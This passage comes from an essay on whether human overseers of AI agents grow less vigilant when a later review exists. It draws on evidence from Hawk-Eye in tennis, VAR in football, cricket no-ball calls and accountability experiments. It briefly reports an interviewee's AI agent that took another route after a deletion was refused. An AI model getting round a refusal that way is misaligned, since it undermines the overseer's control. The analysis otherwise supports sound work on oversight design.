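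The students also knew that researchers were studying them. Bertović mentions another study in which experienced inspectors spent hours on an area that they would normally inspect much faster, because they feared that their superiors would judge them. Once the researchers convinced them that the results were anonymous, they worked as they usually did. Knowing that a researcher was recording every mouse movement may have had a similar effect on the students, which would hide loafing among both first and second checkers. Onnasch, one of the researchers behind the robot experiment, said in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback.

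Habit is probably the most important difference between short experiments and regular work. In hospital interviews, *Double checking medicines* found that staff associated double checks with reduced responsibility and automatic processing, which means checking without much thought. Attitudes like these can take months to form. An hour-long experiment can show how people react to hearing about a second check, but not how they work after a hundred checks without a problem.

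Over those months, the developer would also learn how good her colleague is at checking, which Cymek's first inspectors could never learn about their partners. If he restores three deleted directories in a row, she has the same kind of evidence that led second inspectors to trust the marks in front of them. Telling her about each repair, as suggested earlier, would therefore remind her that the agent makes mistakes but also teach her that he catches them. He could reduce that second effect by also telling her which faults he found too late to repair and which he missed until a customer complained.

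## Tennis line calls before and after ball-tracking review

Professional tennis allows study over a longer period than an hour-long experiment, because officials kept making the same kind of call after players gained the right to challenge them in 2006. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares officials' first calls with and without ball-tracking review. It is the latest version of the study whose model of embarrassed umpires was discussed in the safety-net argument.

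A line judge who calls a ball "in" lets the rally continue, as the developer lets the agent continue by approving a command. Calling it "out" stops play. A wrong "in" call is therefore a miss, and a wrong "out" call is a needless stop.

### The challenge system

Up to nine line umpires each watch their own lines, and a chair umpire can overrule them. Hawk-Eye, the ball-tracking system, uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. When a player challenges a call, a large screen shows the reconstructed landing point to the players, officials and crowd, and the call changes if it doesn't match. In the period studied, players had two or three challenges per set and kept any that succeeded. They rarely ran out, so officials almost always faced the possibility of a challenge.

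Records of ball positions exist from before 2006 because ball-tracking cameras were in use before players could challenge calls. Broadcasters began using Hawk-Eye in 2002 to enhance their commentary, according to Scientific American's *Working Knowledge*. The International Tennis Federation (ITF) also required "shadow" tests, in which a system ran at a tournament but officials didn't use its calls. In October 2005, the ITF approved Hawk-Eye for reviewing decisions, according to its *Line Calling* (2021). The professional tours introduced challenges at the Nasdaq-100 Open in Miami in March 2006, where players won 53 of 161 challenges, Rediff reported.

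### Reconstructing the first calls

The study covers 698 men's singles matches, 109 from seven tournaments without review and 589 from 28 tournaments with it. Of about 474,000 bounces, 16,812 landed within 100 mm of a line and 3,316 within 20 mm. A tennis ball is 67 mm across, so the bounces within 20 mm were all very close calls.

Hawk-Eye recorded where the balls landed but not what the officials called. The researchers used records of successful challenges to recover the original calls that review had changed, and inferred other mistakes from how play continued. For example, if a ball landed out but the player who hit it still won the point, the officials had probably treated it as in. Video of 43 matches showed that the four rules used for these inferences were right between 86% and 98% of the time.

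Having a position for every ball matters because players challenge only some mistakes. *From prediction to execution*, a review of AI in badminton, mentions a model fitted to challenged tennis calls, which predicted that about 8% of calls within 100 mm of a line would be wrong. The rate was 12.5% in the matches with review that Almog and colleagues studied. A company could likewise underestimate how often its overseers miss problems if it relies on the few transcripts that drew complaints.

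### Officials did not become less accurate

Without review, officials made mistakes on 13.9% of calls where the ball landed within 100 mm of a line. With review, the rate was 1.1 percentage points (about 8%) lower after controls for the ball's position and speed, the score and the type of match. The difference isn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.7-point fall to a 0.5-point rise in the mistake rate, so a large loss of accuracy is unlikely.

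The improvement seems to have come from rallies, where mistakes fell by 2.3 points, though this drop is only borderline significant. Mistakes on serves did not change. Officials know roughly where a serve will land and were probably watching closely already. They may have had more room to increase their attention during rallies, when the ball is slower but could land near any line.

These results count against the idea that any safety net makes people relax, but review in tennis corrected only 489 of the 1,769 mistakes (28%) within 100 mm of a line. Even an official who cared only about the final result had good reason to watch the ball. A developer whose colleague can restore nearly every deleted file has more reason to relax than these officials did.

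The final decisions improved much more than the first calls, a distinction that Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, stresses in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024). After corrections, 9.0% of calls within 100 mm of the line were still wrong, compared with 13.9% in matches without review, and most of that improvement came from the corrections.

### More balls called in

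The clearest change was in the kind of mistakes officials made. Among balls within 20 mm of a line, they called 42.8% in without review and 49.0% with it. In both periods, slightly more than half of these balls were actually in, so officials had been too ready to call close balls out before review.

With the same controls, wrong "in" calls on balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line rose by 8.6 percentage points. Based on the published percentages, officials had previously got about 25% of these balls wrong, so this was a relative increase of about 34%. On balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points, from about 40%.

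An earlier version of the paper concludes that the shift took over a year to develop fully. The shift was weaker in tournaments up to mid-2007 than in later ones, and the share of close balls called in rose by about 0.45 percentage points a month, though that rise could be due to chance (p = .11). If the delay is real, an afternoon-long experiment on people who oversee AI agents could miss most of the effect of review.

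The earlier version also found a significant shift only in the early rounds of tournaments, where more of the line umpires are part-timers. The later rounds had fewer matches, so this is weak evidence that skilled officials changed less.

### A changed threshold, not lost sensitivity

The psychometric curve for line calls shows how often officials call a ball "in" depending on where it landed. It is near zero well outside the line, near 100% well inside it, and rises steeply in between. If officials paid less attention, they would confuse balls on the two sides more often, and the curve would rise more gradually. If they only became more reluctant to call a ball "out", the curve would shift outwards but stay just as steep.

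In the earlier version of the paper, the curves with and without review have similar slopes near the line. Almog and colleagues therefore interpret the change on the closest balls as a shift in what officials called, not in how much they saw. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in baseball. The called boundary moved in the first season of challenges, while its sharpness continued its earlier trend, but the league also redefined the strike zone that season.

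The published counts also allow a rough check of sensitivity and threshold (c). A higher c means officials were more reluctant to call a ball out.

| Balls within 100 mm of a line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Balls out that officials called in (misses) | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Balls in that officials called out (needless stops) | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.19 | 2.30 |
| Threshold, c | −0.06 | 0.04 |

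If we treat every call as independent, the rise in c is about three times its standard error. The rise in d′ is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. There is no sign that sensitivity fell across these balls as a whole.

A change in threshold alone explains the calls on the closest balls less well. It would have paired the 4.1-point fall in wrong "out" calls with a rise of about 3.5 points in wrong "in" calls, but the actual rise was 8.6 points. Estimated d′ within 20 mm fell from about 0.92 to 0.78. The sample without review contains only 556 of these balls, so that fall could easily be noise, but the data don't rule out a small loss of sensitivity on the hardest calls. In the earlier version, mistakes on serves within 20 mm also rose by 7.3 points, or 23%. Review can therefore make people worse at some decisions even if their overall accuracy doesn't fall.

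### Why a wrong "out" call is harder to put right

If a player successfully challenges a ball that officials wrongly called in, the player usually wins the point, but on a first serve the server gets a second serve instead. When officials wrongly call a ball out, the call stops the rally, so the chair umpire must decide whether it affected play and then either award the point or order a replay.

The Independent's *Jury still out on Hawk-Eye after first court case* describes a challenge from the 2006 tournament in Miami. Jie Zheng hit a forehand that she thought had won the point, and a line judge called it out. A replay can't restore the players' positions, so if such a ball turns out to have been in, the umpire has to guess whether the opponent could have returned it. One of the players is likely to resent the decision.

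Almog and colleagues think officials called more balls in to avoid this situation. Two other explanations fit the data less well.

Officials seem to have cared more about what happened after a reversal than about how often reversals happened. Review corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and only 22% of wrong "out" calls, so officials who were only avoiding the mistakes that players were most likely to expose would have called more balls out.

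They might also have learned from the screen that they had been calling too many balls out, which would explain both the direction of the change and its slow pace. But at the rates above, review would have exposed about equal numbers of wrong "out" and wrong "in" calls at first, and more wrong "in" calls later, so officials who learned only from reversals would have had little reason to call more balls in. The explanation remains possible because officials could also have learned from television replays or colleagues.

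Changes within matches give some further support. After review overturned an "out" call, officials became 11.5 points more likely to call later close balls in than they were after it upheld one. After it overturned an "in" call, they became 6.7 points less likely to do so. These comparisons don't depend on differences between tournaments before and after 2006. They show that officials reacted to being corrected, but it is less clear whether officials reacted more strongly to one kind of correction. The difference between the two reactions could be due to chance, and other versions of the test give mixed results.

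### Estimating the cost of being overruled

The earlier version of the paper estimates how much worse a wrong "out" call became for officials. In its model, officials weigh the value of a correct call against the mental effort it takes. Economists call this rational inattention and often measure the effort by how much uncertainty it removes.

Let G be what an official gains by making the right call instead of the wrong one when the ball is in, and let κ be the price of attention. If the official chooses the best amount of attention, then

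ln[P(ball in | called in) ÷ P(ball in | called out)] = G ÷ κ.

The left side of the equation measures how well the calls separate balls that are in from balls that are out. It is larger when attention takes less effort or when a correct call is worth more. A matching equation covers balls that are out.

The first step of the estimate sets G to 1 for matches without review and uses the observed calls to estimate how much effort attention takes. This comes to 0.58 for balls that are in and 0.51 for balls that are out. The second step assumes that review didn't make the ball any harder to see, so it keeps those values fixed and solves for G in the matches with review.

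The published estimates imply that G rose to about 1.17 for balls that were in, so wrongly calling one out became 17% worse for the official on average. Players challenged only about 45% of these mistakes, and in the model the whole increase comes from those. An overturned "out" call was therefore 0.17 ÷ 0.45 = 37% worse for the official than an unnoticed one. This is the basis for the paper's statement that officials cared 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out. G hardly changed for wrongly calling a ball in, which suggests that an official's relief at seeing the call corrected roughly cancelled the embarrassment.

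The 37% estimate is sensitive to the share of wrong "out" calls that were corrected. The November 2026 version of the paper puts that share at only 22%, and with that figure the same calculation would give about 78%. The 17% average is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how many players challenged. But the model still treats the entire change as a response to penalties. If officials were learning to see their own bias, the model would count that learning as a penalty. The latest version leaves this model out.

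### Drift towards the error that review can repair

The tennis result suggests the more general hypothesis that when review can easily repair one kind of error but not the other, overseers make more of the repairable kind. In tennis, this meant letting play continue. With AI agents, the easily repaired error is often the needless stop, so the tennis result doesn't imply that people who oversee agents will let more actions through.

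Suppose the developer refuses to let the agent delete the old directory, and her colleague later tells her that the deletion was safe. She can run the command then, and has lost little except some disk space. If she wrongly approves the deletion and there is no backup, her colleague can point out the mistake but can't restore the data. If the hypothesis is right, she will stop more actions of this kind once she expects review.

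| Decision | Repair after wrongly allowing it | Repair after wrongly stopping it | Predicted drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close ball in a rally | Award the point to the challenger | Award or replay the point, often with an argument | Fewer stops |
| Deletion with no backup | None | Run the command later | More stops |
| Edit to a file with saved earlier versions | Restore the earlier version | Run the edit later | Little, or towards whichever is less trouble |
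| Urgent fix to a broken checkout page | Restore the earlier version | None for the sales already lost | Fewer stops |

The last row shows that stopping an agent isn't always the cautious choice. If the web shop can't take payments, an hour's delay costs sales that no reviewer can recover, while a faulty fix may be easy to reverse. The prediction depends on the action and on what the company has prepared. A company that adds backups could lead its overseers to go from stopping too many deletions to approving too many.

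If the safety-net argument is right, adding later review should not change how the developer treats an unrecoverable deletion. If she also cares about what a reviewer will find, she should become stricter about such deletions, because a needless stop is easier to excuse than lost data. The experiment suggested earlier, with a mix of reversible and irreversible actions, could therefore test both ideas.

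Transcript review may also expose missed deletions more often than needless refusals. In tennis, a wrong call in either direction hurts a player, who can challenge it. When a developer misses a deletion, someone eventually notices that the data is gone, but a needless refusal may leave nobody with a reason to complain. Reviewers who start from complaints will then find mostly misses, which gives the developer another reason to refuse. Sampling refusals as well as approvals would weaken that incentive.

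The value of review depends partly on how officials' first calls shift. Almog and colleagues calculate that if both kinds of uncorrected mistake are equally harmful, and correcting a call has no downside, the shift makes review worth about 32% more than if officials had called as before. But officials made more wrong "in" calls, and if one of those does more than about four times the harm of a wrong "out" call, the shift makes review less valuable. Their counts imply that this loss would be at most about a fifth of the value of review, however much more harmful wrong "in" calls are.

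For agents, a miss could easily do more than four times the harm of a needless stop. The safety-net example counted a miss as 100 minutes and a needless stop as 2, a ratio of 50. If overseers begin to make more needless stops and fewer misses, which do more harm, a company that ignored the change would underestimate the value of review. It would overestimate that value if good backups led overseers to miss more and the misses could be only partly repaired.

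### Limits of the tennis evidence

The comparison has no proper control group. Tournaments adopted review at different times, but too few matches are available to compare changes at those that had adopted it with changes at those that hadn't yet. Clay-court tournaments didn't adopt it in this period, but they are a poor control because players could already ask the chair umpire to inspect the ball's mark, which gave officials their own reasons to call a doubtful ball in.

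The researchers tried to rule out other causes. A leading tennis official told them that training, the pool of umpires and the instructions to line judges hadn't changed substantially, and that nobody had told officials to call more balls in. The shift remained sizeable, though less certain, when they compared only tournaments with matches from both periods. Their main measure is the change in the mistake rate for balls just outside the line minus the change for balls just inside it. It stayed close to 14 percentage points after they allowed for serves, ball speed and individual players, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 24 points in the strictest version. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, largely because the matches without review come from only seven tournaments.

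Even in those matches, television commentators could already use Hawk-Eye to show that an official was wrong, so the study compares public criticism after the fact with immediate reversal in the stadium. It may therefore underestimate the effect of introducing review where there was none. Later seasons at Wimbledon can't provide a cleaner comparison because the tournament has replaced its line judges with automated calls, according to Front Office Sports' *Wimbledon’s Rollout of Automated Line Judges Has Been Rocky*.

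Two features of tennis probably make its officials react more strongly to a reversal than a developer would. The reversal happens in front of a crowd, whereas the developer may get a private message. It also comes within moments of the call, while the official still remembers what the ball looked like, rather than a week later. On the other hand, tennis authorities didn't include Hawk-Eye results in officials' formal evaluations for the first couple of years. A company that used transcript reviews in appraisals would add a pressure that these officials didn't face.

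The most important gap for the question of vigilance is that the data cover the officials as a crew, so they can't show whether line umpires changed their calls or chair umpires changed how often they overruled them. Suppose a chair umpire suspects that a ball called in was out. Before 2006, the umpire had to overrule the call or let it stand. Once players could challenge, the umpire could keep quiet and leave the matter to them. Such deferral would increase wrong "in" calls and leave the slopes similar, but so would line umpires becoming more reluctant to call balls out. The tennis data can show that officials stopped play less readily on close balls, but not whether they were leaving the decision to Hawk-Eye.

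## Officials who leave the call to the video review

Football and cricket show deferral more clearly than tennis does, because their rules specify which official must decide and when. Deferral is instructed when the rules require an official to wait for the review, and silent when an official stops making a call they are still responsible for.

If a company tells the developer to let the agent edit a test copy of the web shop freely, because a colleague checks every change before it goes live, she defers to her colleague on instruction. If the company expects her to judge each deletion, but she approves the doubtful ones and leaves her colleague to check them, she defers silently.

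### Why football referees must decide first

In football, a video assistant referee (VAR) watches footage from a separate room and can advise the referee to review a decision. The International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of the game, limits these reviews mainly to goals, penalties, red cards and cases of mistaken identity. The referee makes the final decision, often after watching a replay on a monitor beside the pitch.

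IFAB's *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* requires the referee to decide as if there were no VAR, unless the officials missed the incident altogether. The referee may not give "no decision" and wait for the replay, though letting play continue counts as a decision. IFAB says that without this rule, officiating would become weak and indecisive, there would be too many reviews, and a failure of the technology would cause serious problems.

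Referees also have to decide carefully because the VAR can't correct every mistake. A decision stands unless it was a "clear and obvious error". IFAB's *VAR Protocol Summary*, written for the first trials, gives the test as "was the decision clearly wrong?" rather than whether it was correct.

Suppose a referee is unsure about 100 possible fouls in the penalty area. Replays clearly show a foul in 40 and no foul in 30, while the other 30 remain arguable. If the referee always lets play continue, the video assistant referee (VAR) corrects the 40 missed fouls, and the 30 arguable ones go unpunished. If the referee always awards a penalty, the VAR cancels the 30 that were clearly wrong, and the 30 arguable ones stand. Even if the referee meant to leave all 100 decisions to the VAR, the referee still decides the 30 arguable ones, which are the hardest.

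A developer overseeing an AI agent may likewise approve doubtful deletions so that a colleague can decide when he reviews the transcript. If he restores a directory only when the deletion was clearly wrong, her approval will stand in the arguable cases. He could judge those cases better if he knew what she had been thinking. In England's Premier League, the referee tells the video assistant referee (VAR) what they saw, and the VAR can recommend a change if the footage doesn't match, according to the league's *VAR* page. The developer could attach a one-line reason to each doubtful approval.

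### The delayed offside flag

IFAB's video review protocol does let an assistant referee delay an offside flag when a player is about to score or has a clear run towards the penalty area. A player is offside if they are too close to the opponents' goal when a teammate plays the ball. If the assistant wrongly flags for offside and stops the attack, nobody can recreate it. If the attack continues and ends in a goal, the referee can still disallow the goal.

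The assistant referee still has to make the decision and delays only the interruption. If the attacking team scores, wins a corner or keeps the ball after the attack ends, for example, the assistant referee must then raise the flag. Similarly, the developer overseeing an AI agent could let a doubtful change run on a copy of the shop's files, note her objection at once, and refuse to publish the result.

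Even a short delay in stopping play can have effects that review doesn't undo. If a player commits a violent foul during the delay, the red card stands when the referee later rules that play should already have stopped.

Tennis officials made more of the errors that review could easily correct. Football's rules on second yellow cards, which send a player off, could also show whether referees do the same, but this hasn't been tested. According to IFAB's *The Referee*, the VAR can help to cancel a clearly incorrect second yellow card but can't intervene when the referee fails to show one. If referees respond as tennis officials did, they should show more doubtful second yellow cards under this rule. First yellow cards would make a useful comparison, because the VAR can't review those except for mistaken identity.

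### Referees at the monitor

Referees who go to the monitor nearly always change their decision. *Psychology at the screen* (Walker, Staniforth and colleagues, 2026) used match reports to study 1,520 Premier League matches from four seasons. Referees went to the monitor 250 times. In five of those cases they had not seen the incident. In the other 245, they changed their decision 233 times (95%) and kept it 12 times.

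The high figure doesn't by itself show that referees defer to the VAR. We should expect even referees with independent judgment to change most of these decisions, because the VAR sends them to the monitor only after finding a probable clear error. If VARs are right 95% of the time and referees always judge the replay correctly, referees will change 95% of the decisions. They will also change 95% if VARs are right only 80% of the time and referees accept all the correct advice and three-quarters of the mistaken advice (80% + 0.75 × 20%).

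To measure deference, researchers would need to send referees to the monitor when their first decision was right. They could do this in training by mixing these cases with real errors, much as seeded faults test an overseer. A company could test its developers similarly by having a reviewer query some correct approvals.

Who gives the advice may matter too. Walker and colleagues cite a study of the Dutch top division by Garretsen and colleagues, in which referees were more likely to reject advice from younger, less experienced and lower-ranked VARs. Referees may defer to senior colleagues, but junior VARs also intervened more often, so their advice may have been worse.

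The 95% figure describes what referees do after the VAR has intervened, whereas a live overseer defers before any intervention. If referees had been leaving more decisions to the VAR over time, the number of interventions should have risen, but Walker and colleagues found no significant difference between seasons. However, their data begin two years after the Premier League introduced VAR, so they would not show an early change, and VARs could have hidden a later one by becoming more reluctant to intervene.

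### What football's totals can't show

Most football studies compare final outcomes, which combine the referee's first decision with any correction. If a referee left ten penalties to the VAR and the VAR caught all ten, the season's penalty total would be the same as if the referee had given all ten on the field.

Accuracy figures have a similar problem. Spitz and colleagues examined 2,195 matches in 13 countries and found that accuracy rose from 92.1% for first decisions to 98.3% after VAR. This is good evidence that review corrects mistakes, but it doesn't show whether having a VAR made the first decisions better or worse.

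In *When technology meets judgment*, Johansen, Byrkjedal and colleagues (2026) compared the Premier League before and after VAR with the Championship, England's second division, which had no VAR in either season. Relative to the Championship, the Premier League gained 0.07 penalties, 0.07 red cards and 0.37 yellow cards per match.

However, Premier League referees gave barely more penalties with VAR. The rate rose from 0.27 to 0.28 per match, while in the Championship, which didn't have VAR, it fell from 0.24 to 0.18. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the Championship's fall. The published standard error of 0.007 also looks much too small. If penalties vary from match to match as rare, independent events usually do, the standard error is about 0.047, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The yellow-card result is the most relevant to referees' own behaviour, because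 the VAR doesn't review most yellow cards, but the two leagues were already following different trends before VAR.

Tóth, Dankovics and Tóth (2025, *Distribution and Statistical Analysis of Refereeing Decisions*) found that the Hungarian top division had fewer penalties per touch of the ball in the penalty area in the three seasons after VAR was introduced than in the three before. They suggest that defenders had become more careful because they knew about the cameras. The rate could also have fallen because referees left doubtful fouls to the VAR, which would have led to penalties only for the clear ones. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .0496).

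The largest comparison, *Meta-analysis of the effects of VAR on goals scored and home advantage* (Rogerson, Knight and colleagues, 2024), combined data from 9,076 matches in 20 competitions. Matches averaged 2.9 goals both before and after VAR, and home advantage didn't change significantly. Neither measure shows how closely referees were watching.

### Cricket umpires and the front-foot no-ball

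Cricket has more suggestive evidence of silent deferral. The bowler must land with some part of the front foot behind a line. Otherwise, the umpire should call a no-ball, which gives the batting team a run and protects the batter from most ways of getting out. Failing to call a no-ball is a miss, and calling one on a legal ball is a needless stop.

Until 2020, the umpire on the field was normally responsible for calling front-foot no-balls. A third umpire, who watches replays, checked the bowler's foot only when a batter appeared to be out or the bowling team challenged a "not out" decision. On other balls, a missed no-ball usually went uncorrected.

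Broadcasters' replays from Tests, which are international matches lasting up to five days, revealed some remarkable runs of misses:

| Test match | Bowling shown | No-balls seen on replay | Called by on-field umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Oval, August 2015 | Mitchell Johnson, three overs (18 balls) | 8 | 0 |
| Colombo, November 2018 | Lakshan Sandakan, five overs (30 balls) | Up to 12 | 0 |
| Adelaide, December 2018 | Ishant Sharma, whole match | Up to 16 | 2 |
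| Brisbane, November 2019 | Pakistan's fast bowlers, two sessions | 22 | 1 |

In Colombo, the third umpire did catch two of Sandakan's no-balls. Gollapudi (2019) reports in *TV umpires to call front-foot no-balls in ICC trial* that the batter Ben Stokes would otherwise have been out on those balls. The other no-balls were not reviewed and went unpunished.

*No balls under microscope in Brisbane Test*, from Australian Associated Press, describes the same pattern a year later. Naseem Shah, a 16-year-old playing his first Test, seemed to have dismissed David Warner, but the replay showed a no-ball. The on-field umpire had missed several of Shah's earlier no-balls.

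Former Australia captain Ricky Ponting thought umpires were leaving the call to the replay. During the Adelaide Test, he said in *I don't think umpires are looking* that some of Sharma's no-balls were four to six inches over the line, and that officials now checked the line only if a wicket fell.

### Had the umpires stopped looking?

In *ICC defends no-ball policy*, the general manager of the International Cricket Council (ICC), which runs the international game, defended the umpires. Geoff Allardice said in 2015 that they were still watching the front foot but had been told to call a no-ball "only when they are certain". He explained that a wrong call could deny the bowling team a wicket, whereas umpires could check a replay for a missed no-ball if a wicket fell.

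So the ICC had deliberately raised the umpires' threshold for calling no-balls, because review could correct the most serious misses. The policy had some justification, since most other missed no-balls deprived the batting side of only a run, while a wrong call could do lasting damage. In a 2016 Test in Wellington, an umpire wrongly called a no-ball on a delivery that would have dismissed Adam Voges for 7. Nobody could correct the mistake, and Voges went on to score 239.

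A higher threshold might not explain misses of four to six inches, since an umpire with a good view should be certain about those. But Allardice pointed out that the bowler's back leg can hide the front foot, that the foot can slide after landing, and that the umpire has less than a second to look from the line to the batter. Simon Taufel, a former leading umpire, says in ESPNcricinfo's *Our game is a mental game* that it is very difficult to get every no-ball right from where umpires stand.

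Better data could distinguish between these explanations. If umpires had only started wanting more certainty before calling a no-ball, they would have missed those where the bowler barely overstepped and still called the obvious ones. If they had stopped looking, they would have missed both kinds about equally often. The tennis researchers could make such a comparison because they knew where every ball landed, but the cricket reports describe only a few spells, which broadcasters probably chose because they were unusually bad. There is also no matching count from before replays were available.

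The number of misses also depends on the bowlers. A bowler who hears his first no-ball called can move his run-up back, but without the call he may keep overstepping. Some of the 22 no-balls in Brisbane might not have happened if the umpire had called the first few. Similarly, an agent that is refused the first time it tries to delete something may not try again, although one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees found that the agent took another route.

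The ICC also appears to have marked umpires down for missed no-balls, according to *No-ball calls to stay with on-field umps*. If so, marking umpires down was not enough to prevent the misses in Adelaide or Brisbane.

The same umpires could be very accurate on other decisions. In the 2015 series that included the Oval Test, the ICC judged that 97% of their decisions on whether batters were out were correct before review, its best figure for a five-Test series. Umpires may have focused on the decisions where mistakes mattered more, much as people in the flight simulation neglected the dials while they steered. If so, they were less vigilant about no-balls but not careless in general.

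### Leg-before-wicket decisions and run-outs

Leg-before-wicket decisions provide less evidence than their long records suggest. An umpire gives a batter out leg before wicket if the ball hits the batter's body, usually the leg, and would otherwise have hit the wicket. Players could first challenge these decisions in Test matches in July 2008.

ESPNcricinfo's *Are umpires giving more lbws now than they did before the DRS?* (2020) found that lbws made up 17.7% of bowlers' wickets in the ten years before cricket introduced the Decision Review System (DRS) and 17.3% afterwards, although many commentators believe that review made umpires more willing to give batters out. The share rose from 17% to 21% for spin bowlers but fell from 18% to 15% for fast bowlers.

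Umpires may have become more willing to give batters out against spin, but the players changed too. Spin bowlers now aim straighter, and batters defend with the bat in front of the leg instead of beside it. The figures also count final decisions, including those changed on review, so they can't show whether umpires left doubtful cases for players to challenge.

Run-outs, in which a fielder breaks the wicket before a running batter reaches safety, would provide better evidence. Umpires can openly ask the third umpire, who watches the video, to decide these, so each referral leaves a record. There seem to be no published figures on how the referral rate has changed.

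### Handing over the whole call

On-field umpires had been leaving no-ball calls to the video review without saying so, and the ICC eventually made this an explicit instruction. In a 2016 trial, a third umpire checked every ball, taking an average of eight seconds. Only about 0.3% of the balls were no-balls, and the ICC decided that the system cost too much. It tried again with better technology in 12 matches, where the third umpire called 13 no-balls in 4,717 balls. The ICC reported in February 2020 that all the decisions were accurate. At that month's Women's T20 World Cup, it told on-field umpires not to call front-foot no-balls unless the third umpire advised it. The system reached Test cricket that August.

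No-balls called against fast bowlers in Tests then more than doubled, according to an analysis cited in Wisden's *Pathetic officiating* (2021). If bowlers were overstepping as often as before, officials had previously been catching fewer than half of the no-balls. The share was even lower if bowlers had become more careful because someone was checking every ball.

Some of those missed no-balls must have been hard to see. ESPNcricinfo reports that the spin bowler Ravindra Jadeja went from about seven recorded front-foot no-balls to 52 by early 2024. His foot crosses the line in the air and he drags it back before landing, so an attentive umpire could easily miss the fault. His record also shows how much players respond to penalties, since over roughly the same period he overstepped only twice in T20 matches, where a no-ball gives the batter an extra chance to score with little risk of being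 out.

Leaving a call to the video review creates a new problem when the review fails, because the on-field officials have to make the call again. This happened during the Brisbane Test of December 2021, when the no-ball technology broke down. Ben Stokes bowled 14 no-balls in the opening session, but officials called only two, according to *No-ball tech issues as Warner reprieved* (2021). The third umpire found one of those two because that ball had taken a wicket, so the on-field umpires called at most one of the other 13.

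The umpires had called only one no-ball in 22 at the same ground two years earlier, before they handed over the job, so the breakdown is weak evidence that they had lost the habit of looking. It does show that people can keep relying on a review after it has stopped. Wisden quotes Taufel saying during the match that the third umpire should have been checking every ball, and that he couldn't explain why this hadn't happened. A company that suspends its transcript reviews should tell its live overseers the same day.

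### Faults that nobody checks

Leaving calls to a later review is most dangerous when the review covers only some of them. In cricket before 2020, officials usually checked the video only after a wicket. With AI agents, reviewers may read a transcript only after a crash or a customer's complaint.

Suppose a developer oversees an agent that attempts 50 faulty actions, five of which would cause a visible failure. A colleague investigates and repairs every visible failure. If the developer judges each action herself and catches 70% of both the visible and the hidden faults, she stops 35, her colleague repairs one or two of the rest, and 13 or 14 remain. If she leaves everything to him, he repairs five and 45 remain.

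His record looks perfect either way, because he repairs every failure he learns of. The developer may even become more confident in him as the hidden faults build up. The umpires in Colombo had similar grounds for confidence, since the replay had caught both no-balls that would have cost Stokes his wicket.

An uncalled no-ball usually deprives the batting side of a run and leaves the bowler unaware of his mistake. An agent's mistake can do far more harm without triggering a review. If an agent working on a web shop copies customers' passwords into a log, the shop will keep working and nobody will complain until someone misuses the passwords.

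Reviewing a random sample finds some of these hidden faults, but if a colleague reads one transcript in ten, the developer is the only check on the other nine. She needs to know which actions he will certainly check. If the company has a complete backup and can check every deletion before the backup expires, it can tell her to leave doubtful deletions to him. For all other actions, it should tell her that she may be the only person who checks them.

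## Knowing that one's own decisions will be scored

Cricket's governing body seems to have marked umpires down for missed no-balls, but umpires kept missing them. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, people working with a partner monitored automation better when they expected individual feedback. Whether a score makes people more careful probably depends on how the scoring works.

If the colleague restores a deleted directory, the company benefits whether or not the developer ever hears about it. This kind of safety net may even work better if it's kept secret, because she can't relax in response to it. But if he only scores her decision, the directory stays deleted, and the review helps only by changing what she does, so she has to expect the score or hear about it.

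### What a score needs in order to work

The reviewer has to be able to trace a decision to the person who made it. If three developers share an account, the transcript shows only that one of them approved a deletion, and each can assume that someone else will be blamed. The developer also has to expect the review before she decides, and to hear the results often enough to keep believing that her decisions are reviewed. The reviewer should look at how she reached the decision as well as how it turned out.

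Psychologists study these arrangements as accountability. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, define it by who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Aleksovska (2019) found 266 experiments published up to 2016, and their results don't all agree.

In the standard review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think harder and more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, wants accuracy, cares about the reasoning and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock calls the result "preemptive self-criticism", meaning that people try to anticipate a critic's objections.

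People who already know what a critic wants to hear can say it without thinking the matter through. A developer who knows that her manager hates delays doesn't need to study a command to see which answer will please him. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) points out that people at work usually know their audience.

The timing matters because people who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability made people put more into a failing course of action. This could be a problem with agents even if the company announces the review in advance, because a session is a series of decisions. If the developer approved the agent's plan at ten o'clock, refusing one of its steps at eleven would draw attention to her earlier mistake.

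The developer also needs a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left each person with six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Everyone experienced at least one crash, and people with only one action felt less responsible than the rest. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, so a choice between "approve" and "deny" may be enough. But if refusing only makes the agent try another route, the developer may reasonably feel that the score isn't about her.

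### Accountability and automated aids

The experiments closest to the developer's job gave people an automated aid that was usually right. In the basic task, described in Skitka's *Automation*, eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

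The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed that advice an average of 3.92 times (65%). These error rates left a lot of room for accountability to help.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that students made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is some of the best evidence that expecting to justify one's decisions can counteract automation bias. However, the students were beginners, and the experimenter who would question them was close by.

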